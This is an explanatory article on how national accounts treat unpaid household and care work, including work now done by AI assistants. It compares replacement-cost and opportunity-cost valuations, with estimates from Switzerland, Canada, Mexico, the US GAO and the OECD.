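# Valuing household and care work done by AI in national accounts

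## What GDP counts and why unpaid housework is left out

National accounts are the official statistics of a country's production, income and spending. Their best-known figure, gross domestic product (GDP), covers nearly everything that people sell and much that governments provide free of charge, but it leaves out most of the cooking, cleaning, care and paperwork that people do for their own households. Economists have argued about that omission since the accounts began. It matters in a new way now that AI assistants can do some of this work, because a household can hand a chore to AI without any change in GDP.

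How much a tax return adds to GDP depends on who fills it in, even when the finished form is the same. If a taxpayer pays an accountant €200 to do it, the fee adds €200 to household spending, which GDP includes. If the taxpayer fills it in alone, GDP includes nothing except perhaps a little electricity. If a free chatbot fills it in, the household again pays nothing and the service itself has no clear effect on GDP, although the company behind the chatbot spends money on computers and staff, and the newest accounting rules treat AI as an asset.

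### Value added and the production boundary

Suppose the accountant spends €40 of the €200 on software, electricity and other things that the work uses up. The €200 is gross output, and the €160 left after subtracting these inputs is value added. The subtraction avoids counting the same euro twice, because the firms that sold the software and electricity have value added of their own. GDP is the sum of the value added of all producers resident in a country over a period, plus an adjustment for taxes and subsidies on products.

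Countries compile these figures using shared rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The UN Statistics Division, in *The System of National Accounts (SNA)*, describes it as the "internationally agreed standard set of recommendations" for measuring economic activity. The figures depend on what the rules count as production. In the draft first chapter of the 2025 edition, the United Nations defines production as a physical process that uses labour and assets to turn inputs into outputs, under the responsibility and control of an "institutional unit", such as a household, company or government body. The breeding of fish in a fish farm therefore counts as production, but not their breeding in the open sea.

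Cooking dinner and filling in a tax form both meet that definition, so they fall within what national accountants call the general production boundary. GDP uses a narrower boundary, the SNA production boundary (hereafter "the production boundary"), which excludes most unpaid housework. To measure the excluded work, statisticians compile a satellite account, a supplementary account that follows the concepts of the national accounts but covers something GDP omits.

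### The third-person criterion

Statisticians set the outer boundary of production by asking whether someone else could be paid to do the activity. In *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*, a guidance note that the UN's working group on national accounts endorsed for the 2025 revision, Payne credits this third-person criterion ("third party" in UN texts) to the economist Margaret Reid, who set it out in 1934. Under Oli Hawrylyshyn's 1977 wording, which is used today, a service produced at home counts if a third person hired on the market could produce it "without changing their utility to the members of the household".

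Sleeping, eating and exercising fail the third-party test because nobody can do them on another person's behalf. Studying also fails, because a family can hire a tutor but not someone to learn French in a child's place. Booking a holiday passes, but taking one does not. The test applies to the activity regardless of who or what performs it, so completing a tax return is production whether a spouse, an accountant or a chatbot does it.

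Whether people enjoy an activity doesn't affect whether it counts as production either. Some people garden for pleasure and others dislike it, but the accounts treat both as producers. Payne defends this on the grounds that nobody can observe satisfaction directly and that many people enjoy paid work too. The note cites American diary data from 2013 in which people spent 14% of their unpaid work time in an unpleasant state of mind, compared with 27% of their paid work time. Excluding pleasant activities would remove a good part of the ordinary economy.

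Hawrylyshyn's condition about unchanged utility is strict. A child, for example, probably does not value a bedtime story from a hired sitter as much as one from a parent. Statisticians do not hold to the condition in practice. Under Payne's working rule, an activity counts as long as an equivalent paid service exists somewhere in the world's labour market, so nearly all care counts.

### The odd edges of the boundary

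Within the narrower boundary, GDP counts goods that households produce for themselves but leaves out most services. A family adds to GDP when it grows potatoes and eats them, sews its own clothes or builds its own house. Statisticians estimate a value for the potatoes even though no money changes hands, but boiling them adds nothing to GDP. The SNA justifies the difference by timing. A grower can decide after the harvest whether to sell the crop or keep it, whereas a person cooking for the family has decided who will eat the meal before starting to cook. The distinction is thin, since a cook can also sell a spare portion.

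Work that GDP is defined to include is not always measured well. Collecting water and firewood counts in theory, for example, but the OECD observes that statisticians often document it poorly.

GDP does include two kinds of household service. The first is housing that people own and live in. The accounts treat these owners as producing housing services for themselves and include an estimated value for those services. Payne says the estimate is needed for international comparison because the share of homes that people rent varies widely, and without it a country where most people own their homes would look poorer than one where most people rent. The second is the work of paid domestic staff, which counts because they receive a wage.

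For ordinary repairs and cleaning, GDP counts only what households buy, such as paint, and not the work they do themselves. A small exception also affects software. CIS-Stat's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, drawing on the 2008 edition, explains that organisations that make "knowledge-capturing products" for their own use are producing in the SNA's sense, but by convention households that do the same are not. A budgeting program that someone writes for the family therefore stays outside GDP, even if a chatbot helped.

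In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou pointed out that a man who marries his housekeeper lowers the national income. Suppose the housekeeper earned €30,000 a year. GDP included that sum because it counts paid domestic work but not unpaid housework. After the wedding, the housekeeper does the same work without a wage, and GDP is €30,000 lower. A taxpayer who replaces an accountant with a free chatbot has a similar but smaller effect. The €200 fee disappears from GDP, at least until the accountant finds other work, although the form still gets done.

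### The case for the exclusion, and the replies

The first chapter of the SNA describes meals, childcare, cleaning and repairs as "productive in an economic sense" but excludes them because counting them would make the accounts less useful.

Housework is left out partly because the income it would add to the accounts could not be saved or spent on other things. Valuing a parent's dinners at €10,000 a year would add €10,000 to both the household's income and its consumption without giving the parent any money to spend. That income would have no bearing on inflation or a shortage of demand, which finance ministries and central banks use the accounts to track. The sums would also be large, and the drafters fear that they would swamp the monetary flows and obscure what is happening on markets. Statisticians would also have to estimate prices for services that nobody sells, and Payne lists practical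 difficulty among the reasons for the 2008 edition's treatment.

The drafters' last argument is that if unpaid housework counted as production, everyone who does it would become self-employed, and unemployment would be "virtually impossible by definition". They call the position of the boundary a compromise, "but a deliberate one". When the draft chapter went out for global consultation, 22 respondents sent 54 comments and none raised a substantive issue, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* (2024). This is weak evidence of agreement, because the consultation covered only whether the text was clear and reflected decisions already taken, and did not reopen the question of where the boundary should be.

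People have objected to leaving out unpaid work since the rules were first drawn up. According to UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's development economics institute, the designers of the early accounts hired Phyllis Deane, a 23-year-old researcher, to test their method in several African countries. She found that it missed a great deal of subsistence work and that women did a disproportionate share of what it missed. She concluded that a government wanting both growth and a fair distribution would have to count women's non-market work, but her advisers ignored this conclusion in their report.

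The best-known critic is Marilyn Waring, a New Zealand economist and former member of parliament, who argued in *If Women Counted* (1988) that governments overlook in their policies the work they leave out of their accounts. In *Time-use data can clarify crucial inputs to Health for All*, Waring (2022) calls unpaid work the largest sector of the economy. Whether it is the largest depends on how an hour of it is priced, and different methods give quite different results. But the drafters also accept that its value is large, since they worry that including it would swamp the market figures. They treat its size as a reason to leave it out, while Waring treats it as a reason governments need to count it when they plan.

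One official reason for leaving out unpaid housework is that its estimated value is not income anyone can spend, but the same is true of the estimated rent on owner-occupied homes, which GDP includes. Another is that counting housework as production would make nearly everyone employed. That argument has lost most of its force since 2013, when the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets the standards for labour statistics, separated "work" from "employment". Under its resolution, work includes producing goods and services for one's own use, while employment means only work for others in exchange for pay or profit. A government can therefore count a parent's hours of housework without classing the parent as employed. As for the difficulty of setting prices, Payne judges it increasingly feasible to value household services in a way that countries can compare, citing a 2016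 international classification of time use and a 2017 UN guide on valuation.

The argument that imputed values would swamp market activity is the hardest to dismiss. Anyone who uses GDP to judge whether an economy is overheating has good reason to want the imputed value of housework kept apart. A separate table would do this while still measuring the work. *Unpaid Household Service Work* (2020), a paper from the UN's Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts, proposed an extended GDP to accompany the usual figure without replacing it. It warned that growth rates alone miss shifts of activity between the market and the home, and that ignoring the home could tilt policy towards the paid economy. A commission under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi had already recommended in 2009 that measures of progress treat unpaid household services as additional household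 income.

### What the 2025 SNA decided

The UN Statistical Commission, the body of national statisticians that approves the rules, adopted the 2025 SNA at its meeting of 4–7 March 2025 (*Report on the fifty-sixth session*, 2025). This sixth version keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 version, according to the summary in the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*. The production boundary is unchanged, and unpaid household services remain outside GDP.

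The advice about measuring these services has changed. Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024), presenting the plans before adoption, described three new chapters on well-being and sustainability, one of which covers unpaid household service work among other topics. The draft of that chapter, the United Nations' *Measuring well-being*, calls the exclusion "a significant limitation" on GDP as a measure of well-being, since the missing services directly affect people's health and education. It encourages countries to publish supplementary "extended accounts", which serve the same purpose as satellite accounts. No account is mandatory, and each country can choose according to its priorities and resources, but any country that compiles one is asked to follow the common description. The Commission noted that some member states were concerned about resource constraints in implementing the new SNA, so the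 supplementary tables will probably arrive slowly and unevenly.

The chapter names eleven types of unpaid household service work:

| Type of service | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Childcare | Feeding, washing and dressing children, helping with homework, supervision |
| Adult care | Nursing tasks, help with daily life, emotional support |
| Nutrition | Preparing meals and drinks |
| Transport | Driving family members, and also driving oneself |
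| Household management | Cleaning, bills and administration, repairs, gardening, pet care, arranging travel |
| Laundry and clothing | Washing, ironing, mending |
| Shopping | Choosing goods and bringing them home |
| Information services | Material that people produce unpaid for others on digital platforms |
| Other household production | Whatever the other types miss |
| Organisation-based volunteering | Unpaid work through a charity or similar body |
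| Direct volunteering | Unpaid work for another household, with no organisation involved |

The first nine categories concern work for one's own household or family, although information services fit that description awkwardly. Payne's example is Wikipedia, without which readers would have to buy an encyclopaedia. Preparing a tax return belongs under household management. Payne notes that online administration could raise productivity in that category, and that households may end up doing tasks that paid clerks used to do for them. He makes a similar point about shopping. The note does not discuss AI assistants, but they now work on these tasks.

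For each type of service, the chapter calls for estimates of the time people spend, the money value of what they produce and the cost of the goods and services they use up. It calls for separate figures for women and men because women do more of this work in most countries. The hours usually come from time-use surveys, in which people record what they did over a day. The money value is harder to estimate. Most statisticians multiply the hours by a wage, and they have to choose between what a hired worker would earn and what the person could have earned in the same time.

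## Valuing hours at what a hired worker would cost

Statisticians call the hired worker's wage the replacement cost of an unpaid hour, and the person's own forgone pay its opportunity cost. To value unpaid work at replacement cost, they ask a sample of people how they spent one day and pick out the activities that pass the third-person criterion. They then scale those hours up to the whole population and multiply them by the hired worker's hourly wage.

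The main manual is the *Guide on Valuing Unpaid Household Service Work*, published in 2017 by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Most of its writers worked in national statistical offices. Japan's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) translated the guide, including its chapter of examples from nine countries, titled *ケース・スタディ* ("Case Studies").

In 2014 about 91.1 million Mexicans did unpaid household work, for an average of 27 hours a week, according to the country's statistics institute, INEGI. That comes to 2.46 billion hours a week, or about 128 billion a year. Domestic workers earned the equivalent of roughly €1.06 an hour, so the year's unpaid work was worth €135 billion at that wage. INEGI took the hours from an employment survey, while Canada, Australia, Moldova and the United States take them from time diaries.

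### What a time diary records

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has run the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) since 2003. Interviewers ask one person in each household what they did the previous day, and BLS sorts the answers into more than 400 activities. The survey collected over 20,000 diary days in 2003 and about 14,000 in 2004, according to *Accounting for Household Production* (Landefeld, Fraumeni and Vojtech, 2009). Earlier American surveys collected between 1,200 and 10,000, at intervals of several years. ATUS diaries now run to 2025, the year covered by BLS's *Time spent providing primary care to household children in 2025*.

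Statistics Canada repeats its diary survey about every five years. It assigns each person a day in advance and interviews them within 48 hours of it. Respondents list what they did that day in order, with the times, the place and who was with them. Since 1992 the agency has spread the interviews over all seven days of the week and over a full year, because people garden in summer and shovel snow in winter. Too many weekend diaries distort the result, which is partly why Landefeld and colleagues left out an American survey from 1992–93 that leaned heavily towards weekends.

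A diary normally records one main activity for each stretch of time, so that the day adds up to 24 hours. Someone who cooks while listening for a baby in the next room reports only cooking. Statistics Canada counted only main activities in its valuations because it had no established way of handling the others. It first asked about simultaneous activities in 2010. ATUS interviewers ask separately about time spent minding a child under 13 while doing something else, but most estimates leave those hours out of the main total.

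The answers also depend on what interviewers ask. American men reported 1.1 hours of childcare a week in 1985 and 2.4 hours in 2004. Fathers probably did spend more time on it, but interviewers for the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) also asked an extra question about childcare because earlier surveys seemed to have missed some of it. Landefeld and colleagues say nobody knows how much of the change between surveys comes from such differences in design.

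### Sorting the hours

BLS's *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025) sorts activities into three levels and gives examples. Paying bills and filling in tax forms, for instance, fall under financial management, which is part of household management, which is part of household activities. Making a shopping list has the same code whether the person writes it on paper or dictates it to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, because the code depends on what the person was doing and not on the tool.

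Statisticians apply the third-person criterion to these codes, because they cannot judge every entry in every diary. Landefeld and colleagues grouped the ATUS codes into seven kinds of household production and left out personal care and volunteering. In 2004 American adults spent an average of 25 hours a week on the seven:

| Activity | Hours per week, 2004 |
|---|---|
| Housework | 5.2 |
| Odd jobs | 4.5 |
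| Cooking | 3.9 |
| Travel | 3.6 |
| Shopping | 3.2 |
| Childcare | 3.1 |
| Gardening | 1.5 |

Activity codes are too broad to apply the test precisely. The code for household organisation and planning covers booking and paperwork, which someone could be hired to do, but also opening one's own presents alone. Pet care includes petting the cat. Travel is a larger problem because it takes up so many hours that a careless rule can noticeably change the total. Driving counts as production but riding as a passenger does not, so, as Payne points out, a diary has to record who was driving.

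The codes also affect the wage that statisticians attach to an hour. When a woman fills in her own tax form, BLS codes the time as financial management, but if she helps her husband with his, the time counts as helping household adults. An agency that prices each category separately could therefore apply two different wages to the same kind of work.

### A housekeeper's wage or a specialist's

Once the hours are ready, statisticians still have to choose a wage. They can use a generalist wage, pricing every task at a housekeeper's pay, or they can match each task with the occupation that does it for a living. The guide's examples of specialists, in ESRI's translation, are a cook for preparing meals and a childminder for looking after children. A bookkeeper would be the obvious match for household accounts.

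Suppose someone in Switzerland spends an hour cooking dinner, an hour helping a child with homework and an hour on a tax return. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office publishes the rates it uses for such tasks, which include everything an employer pays. At its 2013 rates, in Swiss francs, the evening comes out like this:

| One hour of | Generalist rate | Specialist rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking dinner | 36.80 | 37.10 |
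| Helping with homework | 36.80 | 64.60 |
| Filling in a tax return | 36.80 | 60.70 |
| **All three** | **110.40** | **162.40** |

The specialists' total is 47% higher, and nearly all of the difference comes from the homework and the tax return. If the same person had cooked, cleaned and done the laundry, the specialist total would have been 113.00, only 2% above the housekeeper's. Household AI assistants mostly do the kind of paperwork on this list, where the two wages differ most.

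For a whole country the gap depends on how people spend their hours and on how poorly domestic workers are paid. In 2003 American data, Harley Frazis and Jay Stewart of BLS found that specialist wages raised the value of household production by only about 10%, because most of the time went on tasks that pay little in the market. Elsewhere the difference was larger, as the examples in ESRI's chapter show:

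| Country and year | Mostly generalist | Specialist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1992 | C$234.5 billion | C$296.6 billion | 26% |
| Moldova, 2014 | 35.4% of GDP | 43.6% of GDP | 23% |
| Mexico, 2014 | €135 billion | €253 billion | 87% |

Generalist estimates rarely apply a housekeeper's wage to every task. Statistics Canada's generalist estimate valued childcare at the pay of childcare workers, and Moldova's statisticians valued building and repairs separately because a domestic worker could hardly do them. INEGI's hybrid estimate for Mexico uses domestic workers' pay for tasks that families commonly hire someone to do at home, and specialist pay for the rest. It comes to €207 billion, between INEGI's other two estimates.

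Time-use diaries in Moldova recorded little household paperwork. Moldovans reported about 167,000 hours of household management a month, out of 257 million hours of unpaid work. Valuing the household management hours at office-service pay instead of a domestic worker's pay almost triples their value but makes no visible difference to the national total. Time-use surveys may well miss much of this work, because people do it in short bursts on a phone while mainly doing something else.

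Statisticians disagree about which wage to use. Statistics Canada preferred the generalist estimate, as did Moldova's statisticians, who reasoned that it reflects what households actually pay for domestic help. Swiss statisticians argued that no single occupation covers the whole range of household work, since a housekeeper rarely does repairs, administration or much of the care. They suggested separate rates for at least three groups of activities.

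The Australian Bureau of Statistics had a similar objection. Few people in Australia worked as all-round housekeepers who cook, clean, garden and mind children, so there was no proper market wage to use. The bureau chose a hybrid method, using specialist occupations in which demand would rise immediately if households stopped doing the task themselves. If more people ate out, for example, restaurants would need more cooks and kitchen hands.

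The hybrid seems the most defensible of the three because it follows how families hire help. They may well pay one person to clean and iron, but few would hire the same person to do their taxes.

### Amateurs and professionals

Replacement cost assumes that an hour of unpaid work produces as much as an hour of paid work, which is often untrue. Suppose a tax return takes its owner three hours and would take a bookkeeper one. At the Swiss specialist rate, the owner's work is valued at 182.10 francs, three times the 60.70 francs for the bookkeeper's, although both produce the same completed form.

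The remedy is to scale down the wage:

*value = hours × specialist wage × productivity relative to a professional*

Here the amateur completes a third of a form per hour, so the adjusted wage is a third of 60.70 francs, or about 20, which is well below the housekeeper's 36.80. The three hours are again worth 60.70 francs. In 2005 a panel of the US National Academies recommended an adjustment of this kind for differences in both skill and effort, and Landefeld and colleagues tried quality-adjusted wages in their account.

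Hardly anyone has measured the last term in the formula, and even its direction is uncertain for some tasks. The Australian statisticians noted that a housekeeper probably cleans faster than a parent who is also watching small children, but may clean less thoroughly. Statistics Canada simply applied the specialist's wage, while acknowledging that household members might work under very different conditions and at a very different pace.

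International guidance gets round the problem by using the pay of less qualified workers. The United Nations recommends specialist wages but suggests, for home repairs, the rate of an apprentice or labourer instead of a qualified tradesperson's. ISWGNA's *Guidance note on unpaid household activities*, from the UN working group that endorsed Payne's recommendations, also warns against using the hourly pay of highly qualified people. This is a sensible shortcut, but an apprentice plumber's pay reflects training contracts and local rules, and is a poor guide to how long a homeowner takes to fix a tap.

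### Wages or the employer's full cost

An estimate can value an hour of cleaning at a cleaner's take-home pay, the wage before tax, or the employer's full cost, which adds social insurance contributions and smaller items such as training and recruitment. Take-home pay is the hardest to justify, because a household that hires someone has to cover the tax as well. Moldova's labour force survey records only take-home pay, so the statisticians there divided it by 0.825 to add back the 17.5% of the wage that goes to income tax and social contributions.

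The United Nations recommends using wages before tax. The Swiss use the full cost to the employer, reasoning that a family that hires someone to do its own work becomes an employer. The full cost also fits the national accounts better, since they count employers' contributions as part of ordinary workers' pay. The choice often depends on what data are available. The Australian Bureau of Statistics left out pension contributions and accident insurance because it had no figures for them by occupation and hour.

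In Switzerland wages make up 78–81% of the full cost of labour, depending on the industry, so an estimate based on full cost is 23–28% higher than one based on wages alone. Canada's total rose by about as much when Statistics Canada switched from a generalist's pay to specialists' pay. Statistics Canada also added 15% to the pay of personal service and childcare workers to allow for the meals and lodging that some of them receive.

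### How far the wage moves the total in Switzerland

For 2013 the Swiss Federal Statistical Office valued the country's unpaid work at 401 billion francs, in an economy with a GDP of about 635 billion. Housework accounted for 267 billion, care for 93 billion and volunteering for 41 billion. These figures cover labour only, without equipment or materials. The office then valued the same hours again using four other sets of wages:

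| Choice of wage, francs per hour | Housework | Care and volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Official method, 14 separate rates | 35.10 to 60.70 | 50.10 to 87.40 |
| Two rates from official wage data | 36.80 | 56.40 |
| Two rates that the federal court recommends for valuing housework | 30.60 | 38.40 |
| Average for all employees | 58.90 | 58.90 |
| Recommended minimum for domestic staff | 22.00 | 22.00 |

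The four alternatives differed from the official total by about 10% to 50%, and the value of housework changed the most. These differences range from 40 billion francs, or roughly 6% of GDP, to about 200 billion. The average wage gave the highest total and the domestic minimum the lowest. Each applies a single rate to the same hours, so the total at the average wage must be about 2.7 times the total at the domestic minimum. The Swiss statisticians considered neither total reliable.

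Cutting 14 wage rates to two changed the total less than switching the source of those two rates from the wage survey to the court's recommendation. Comparisons between countries are therefore risky even when both say they use replacement cost, because one may have taken its wages from a survey of employers and the other from a recommended scale.

In a Polish study, *Households' invisible input to the economy*, Marszalek (2025) found that using different wages did not change the share of unpaid work in total household production. This need not contradict the earlier results, because if labour makes up most of the total, a higher wage raises both the value of unpaid work and the total, so the share hardly changes even though the amount in złoty does.

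### The American estimate of 2026

The newest large estimate comes from *Unpaid Household Work*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, published on 17 September 2026. Senator Casey had asked GAO to estimate women's unpaid contribution to the economy, citing an International Labour Organization estimate that this work was equal to 9% of American GDP in 2016. The GAO report covers both men and women.

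GAO used ATUS diaries from 2021 to 2024. On a typical day, 87.3% of people did some unpaid household work, for an average of about 3.72 hours. GAO puts the market value of a day's work at around $70, which implies roughly $19 an hour. For the whole country in 2024, it estimates the total at no less than $5.6 to $6.0 trillion, or 19.2–20.2% of GDP. Domestic tasks such as cooking and cleaning make up $4.3 to $4.4 trillion of that, and caregiving $1.1 to $1.4 trillion.

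Most of the uncertainty is in the value of care. The top of the range is only about 2% above the bottom for domestic tasks, but more than a quarter above it for caregiving. The overall range is only about 7%, close to the small gap that Frazis and Stewart found between generalist and specialist wages in the first year of ATUS data. The figure could still be off by more than 7%, because the totals spread much further in the Swiss tests, which also varied the source of the wages.

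Press reports gave different totals. Osmonbekov (2026), in *$6 trillion a year in unpaid labor isn't counted in GDP*, used the top of GAO's main range. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Finally Measured Your Unpaid Labor* (2026), a blog post about the same study, gave $5.6 to $7.4 trillion, or up to a quarter of GDP. The $7.4 trillion figure almost certainly includes secondary childcare, the time people spend watching children while doing something else. GAO leaves this out of its main range but notes that including it would raise the total, which is why it describes its estimate as "at least" $5.6 trillion.

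The $5.6 trillion is best read as the hours of work multiplied by the going rate for it. None of these sums is what Americans would pay if they all stopped doing their own housework, because today's wages reflect a market in which most families cook and clean for themselves. If millions of households looked for cooks and childminders at once, pay in those jobs would rise. Misty Heggeness, an economist at the University of Kansas, told Osmonbekov that if families had to buy these services, living would become more expensive and their pay would be worth less.

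The US collects new time-use diaries every year but has been slow to value the unpaid work they record. The United Nations recommends a new valuation at least every five years and ideally every quarter. As of May 2026, the latest published estimates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, stopped at 2020. The bureau issued a working paper with newer figures in June, after the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had begun its study. Bureaucracy Times suspects that the study prompted the update, but its only evidence is the timing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which collects the diaries, has looked into valuing unpaid work but has not produced an estimate. In March 2026 its officials told GAO they were unsure whether they would have the resources to do so.

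## Valuing hours at the wage given up

Opportunity cost values an hour of cooking at the pay the cook gives up, so a surgeon's hour is worth several times a student's, even if both make the same omelette. Replacement cost gives both hours the same value. Opportunity cost makes more sense as a measure of the cook's time than of the food, and economists have had a theory of the value of time since 1965.

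### The last hour at home

Economists already counted the earnings a student gives up as a cost of education when Gary Becker's *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965) extended the idea to everything people do outside paid work. An evening at the theatre costs the ticket plus whatever the playgoer could have earned that evening. Becker treats the household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' time to make the things they want.

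People can turn time into money by working, so Becker combined a household's limited hours and limited budget into one constraint, which he called full income. Suppose a person has 100 hours a week left after sleep and personal care, can earn $20 an hour after tax and has no other income. Their full income is $2,000 a week. If they spend 40 hours on paid work, 25 on housework and 35 on leisure, they earn $800 and give up the other $1,200, $500 for housework and $700 for leisure.

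Suppose a person earns $20 an hour after tax, and one more hour at home, spent on a backlog of laundry, would be worth $30 to them. Working an hour less and doing the laundry leaves them $10 better off. The next hour at home is worth a little less, because people do the most pressing jobs first. The person keeps moving hours from paid work to the home until the last one is worth $20, since another would be worth less than the pay given up. The same reasoning puts the last hour of leisure at $20. The calculation uses the wage after tax because that is the money the person gives up.

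Only the last hour is worth $20, and the earlier ones are worth more. Economists sometimes criticize the method for valuing them all at $20, but GDP treats goods the same way. It values every loaf of bread at the market price, which is the most that the most reluctant buyer would pay, and so leaves out consumer surplus, the extra that other buyers would have paid.

### When people cannot choose their hours

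Becker's argument assumes that people can sell as many or as few hours as they like at a steady wage, but few can. An employee with a 40-hour contract usually cannot stay for a 41st paid hour or go home after the 38th. Their last hour at home is worth less to them than their wage if they wanted more paid work, and more than their wage if they wanted less. Schreyer and Diewert (2014), in *Household Production, Leisure, and Living Standards*, point out that, strictly, a full-time worker meets the condition only if their contract matches the hours they want.

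Someone who is looking for a job and cannot find one gives up no pay by cleaning the kitchen. The same is true of someone who wanted to keep working but had to leave at a compulsory retirement age. If someone retired by choice, their time at home must be worth at least the pay they turned down, but nobody observes that pay, so a statistician has to guess it.

The simplest version of the model also assumes that people care only about having a clean kitchen, not about who cleans it. Anyone whose after-tax wage is above a housekeeper's would then hire one and do no housework, and anyone who earns less would never hire one. In reality, many well-paid people cook and look after their own children. Schreyer and Diewert therefore adopt a change that the economists Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter proposed in 1975, in which time spent cooking or cleaning can itself be pleasant or unpleasant.

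### When each wage is right

In Schreyer and Diewert's model a household can do its own housework, hire help or mix the two, and an hour of either gets the same amount done. An hour of one's own work therefore saves an hour of hired work, so its product is worth the hired worker's wage. If a person who could have earned more still chooses to do the hour, they must be getting something else out of it:

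*own after-tax wage = hired worker's wage + value of doing the hour oneself*

If a parent who could earn $40 an hour stays with a toddler when a nanny would cost $18, the parent produces $18 worth of childcare and gets $22 worth of time with the child. The value a person gets from doing the work themselves can also be negative. Someone who does a chore and whose wage is below the hired worker's must dislike doing it, or they would do more of it.

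The right wage then depends on what the figure is for and on whether the person can choose their paid hours:

| | To value only what the household produced | To value everything people get from their time, including leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Person can choose paid hours | Hired worker's wage | Own after-tax wage |
| Person cannot choose paid hours | Hired worker's wage | Hired worker's wage |

The left-hand column supports what most statisticians do. The top right cell shows why replacement cost is an incomplete measure of welfare, since it misses the $22 of time with the child. In the bottom right cell, even leisure is valued at the hired worker's wage, because a jobless person who rests for an hour instead of cleaning gives up no pay, only the money they would have saved by not hiring a cleaner.

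In the model, the hired wage exactly equals the value of what an hour of housework produces only in households that both hire help and do some of the work themselves. Schreyer and Diewert assume that doing both is the norm, and say they have no evidence on how common the other cases are. For the many families who never hire a cleaner, replacement cost is better read as a ceiling on the value of what the last hour produced, since they would hire someone if another hour of housework were worth more than the wage.

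### A lawyer and a cleaner

Suppose a lawyer takes home $90 an hour and a cleaner takes home $16. Each spends ten hours on the same housework and does it equally well. A housekeeper would charge $18 an hour.

| Ten hours of housework | Lawyer | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| At replacement cost | $180 | $180 |
| At opportunity cost | $900 | $160 |
| Difference | +$720 | −$20 |

The $180 measures how much housework got done, which is what a satellite account needs, and it should be the same for both homes because they are equally clean. The $900 and the $160 measure the wages each person gives up by doing the ten hours of housework, and therefore show who would gain by handing it over. The lawyer could pay a housekeeper $180, work ten more hours and keep $720, while the cleaner would lose $20 by doing the same. Someone deciding whether a dishwasher or an AI assistant is worth its price also needs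 to know the wages they give up, because the purchase saves them time.

Schreyer and Diewert's formula treats the lawyer's extra $720 as the value of doing the work personally. That is plausible for bathing a baby but hard to believe for cleaning a bathtub. More likely, the lawyer is on a salary and could not have earned the $900 by working another ten hours. Hiring help also costs more than the hourly rate suggests, because households need many chores done at odd moments and may have to pay a helper for idle time or for a minimum number of hours.

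If the cleaner is indifferent to who does the chores, the product itself is worth $16 an hour in the model, because a household that can do the job for $16 would not pay $18.

### The two methods in the G7

The best-known comparison covers the G7 countries in 2015. In *Including unpaid household activities*, a paper from the OECD's statistics directorate, Van de Ven, Zwijnenburg and De Queljoe (2018) valued hours from time-use surveys at replacement cost and at opportunity cost (the wage given up), adding a small amount for the use of household equipment. Unpaid household services were worth between 14.7% of GDP (Canada) and 25.6% (Italy) at replacement cost, and between 43.7% (Japan) and 68.6% (Germany) at opportunity cost.

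The OECD estimates opportunity cost roughly, applying the economy's average after-tax wage to everyone's hours, so a lawyer's hour counts the same as a cleaner's. A full version would use age, sex and education to estimate what each group could earn. The gap between the OECD's methods therefore reflects only how far domestic workers' pay falls below the average.

The gap between the replacement cost and opportunity cost totals varies a great deal between countries. Schreyer and Diewert give figures for 25 countries in 2008, using earlier OECD estimates. The replacement cost total was 43% of the opportunity cost total in the United Kingdom and South Korea, and 44% in the United States. In Hungary it was 99%, because the replacement wage and the wage given up were almost the same.

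The choice also changes growth rates. The table shows average annual growth in real GDP, first as published and then with unpaid household services added:

| | Official GDP | With unpaid services at replacement cost | With unpaid services at opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1981–2015 | 2.39% | 2.25% | 1.96% |
| United Kingdom, 1995–2014 | 2.10% | 1.88% | 1.66% |
| United States, 1975–2016 | 2.80% | 2.46% | 2.15% |

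Growth is lower in both right-hand columns because people, mainly women, moved from housework into paid jobs, so the unpaid part grew more slowly than the rest. A higher wage gives that slower-growing part more weight. In a recession the effect can reverse. From 2008 to 2010 official US GDP shrank by 0.16% a year, while the opportunity cost version grew by 0.07%.

Van de Ven and colleagues assumed that an hour of housework produces the same amount every year, which they call "hardly plausible" given better appliances. Changes in the surveys also distort the growth rates. The opportunity cost method lowers measured British growth between 2000 and 2005 from 2.76% to 0.97% a year, and the OECD team wonder whether that reflects the economy or inconsistent time-use data. The levels are more reliable than the growth rates, but they also depend heavily on the wage used.

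### Canada's two answers

Besporstov and Sinclair (2022) estimated both replacement cost and opportunity cost for Statistics Canada in *Estimating the economic value of unpaid household work in Canada*. For replacement cost, they matched 20 activities with groups of occupations in each province. For opportunity cost, they used average pay by sex, age group and province, both before and after tax. They describe pay before tax as the cost to society, which loses the output, and pay after tax as the private cost to the person.

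| Value of unpaid work in Canada, 2019 | C$ billion | Share of GDP | Women's share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | 581.6 | 25.2% | 58.7% |
| Opportunity cost after tax | 754.9 | 32.7% | 57.9% |
| Opportunity cost before tax | 860.2 | 37.2% | 56.9% |

The hours come from 2015 diaries, so all the change in these totals since then is a change in wages.

Statistics Canada estimated replacement cost at 26.0% of GDP for 2015, while the OECD's estimate for the same year, for labour alone, was 11.5%. The OECD probably used too low a wage. In *Development of Estimates for Household Production of Non-Market Services in OECD Countries*, a review for a Canadian research institute, Gee (2015) found that the OECD's estimates for 2008 priced an hour of Canadian housework at US$5.38, against an average of US$8.39 across 14 countries. Opportunity cost in Canada is more than three and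 a half times replacement cost with the OECD's wages, but only about 1.3 to 1.5 times with Statistics Canada's.

Opportunity cost is not always higher than replacement cost. When Besporstov and Sinclair priced each task at the wage of the best-paid occupation that could do it, their replacement-cost estimate for 2015 rose from C$517 billion to C$797 billion. Their opportunity-cost estimate, based on people's own pay before tax, was C$778 billion.

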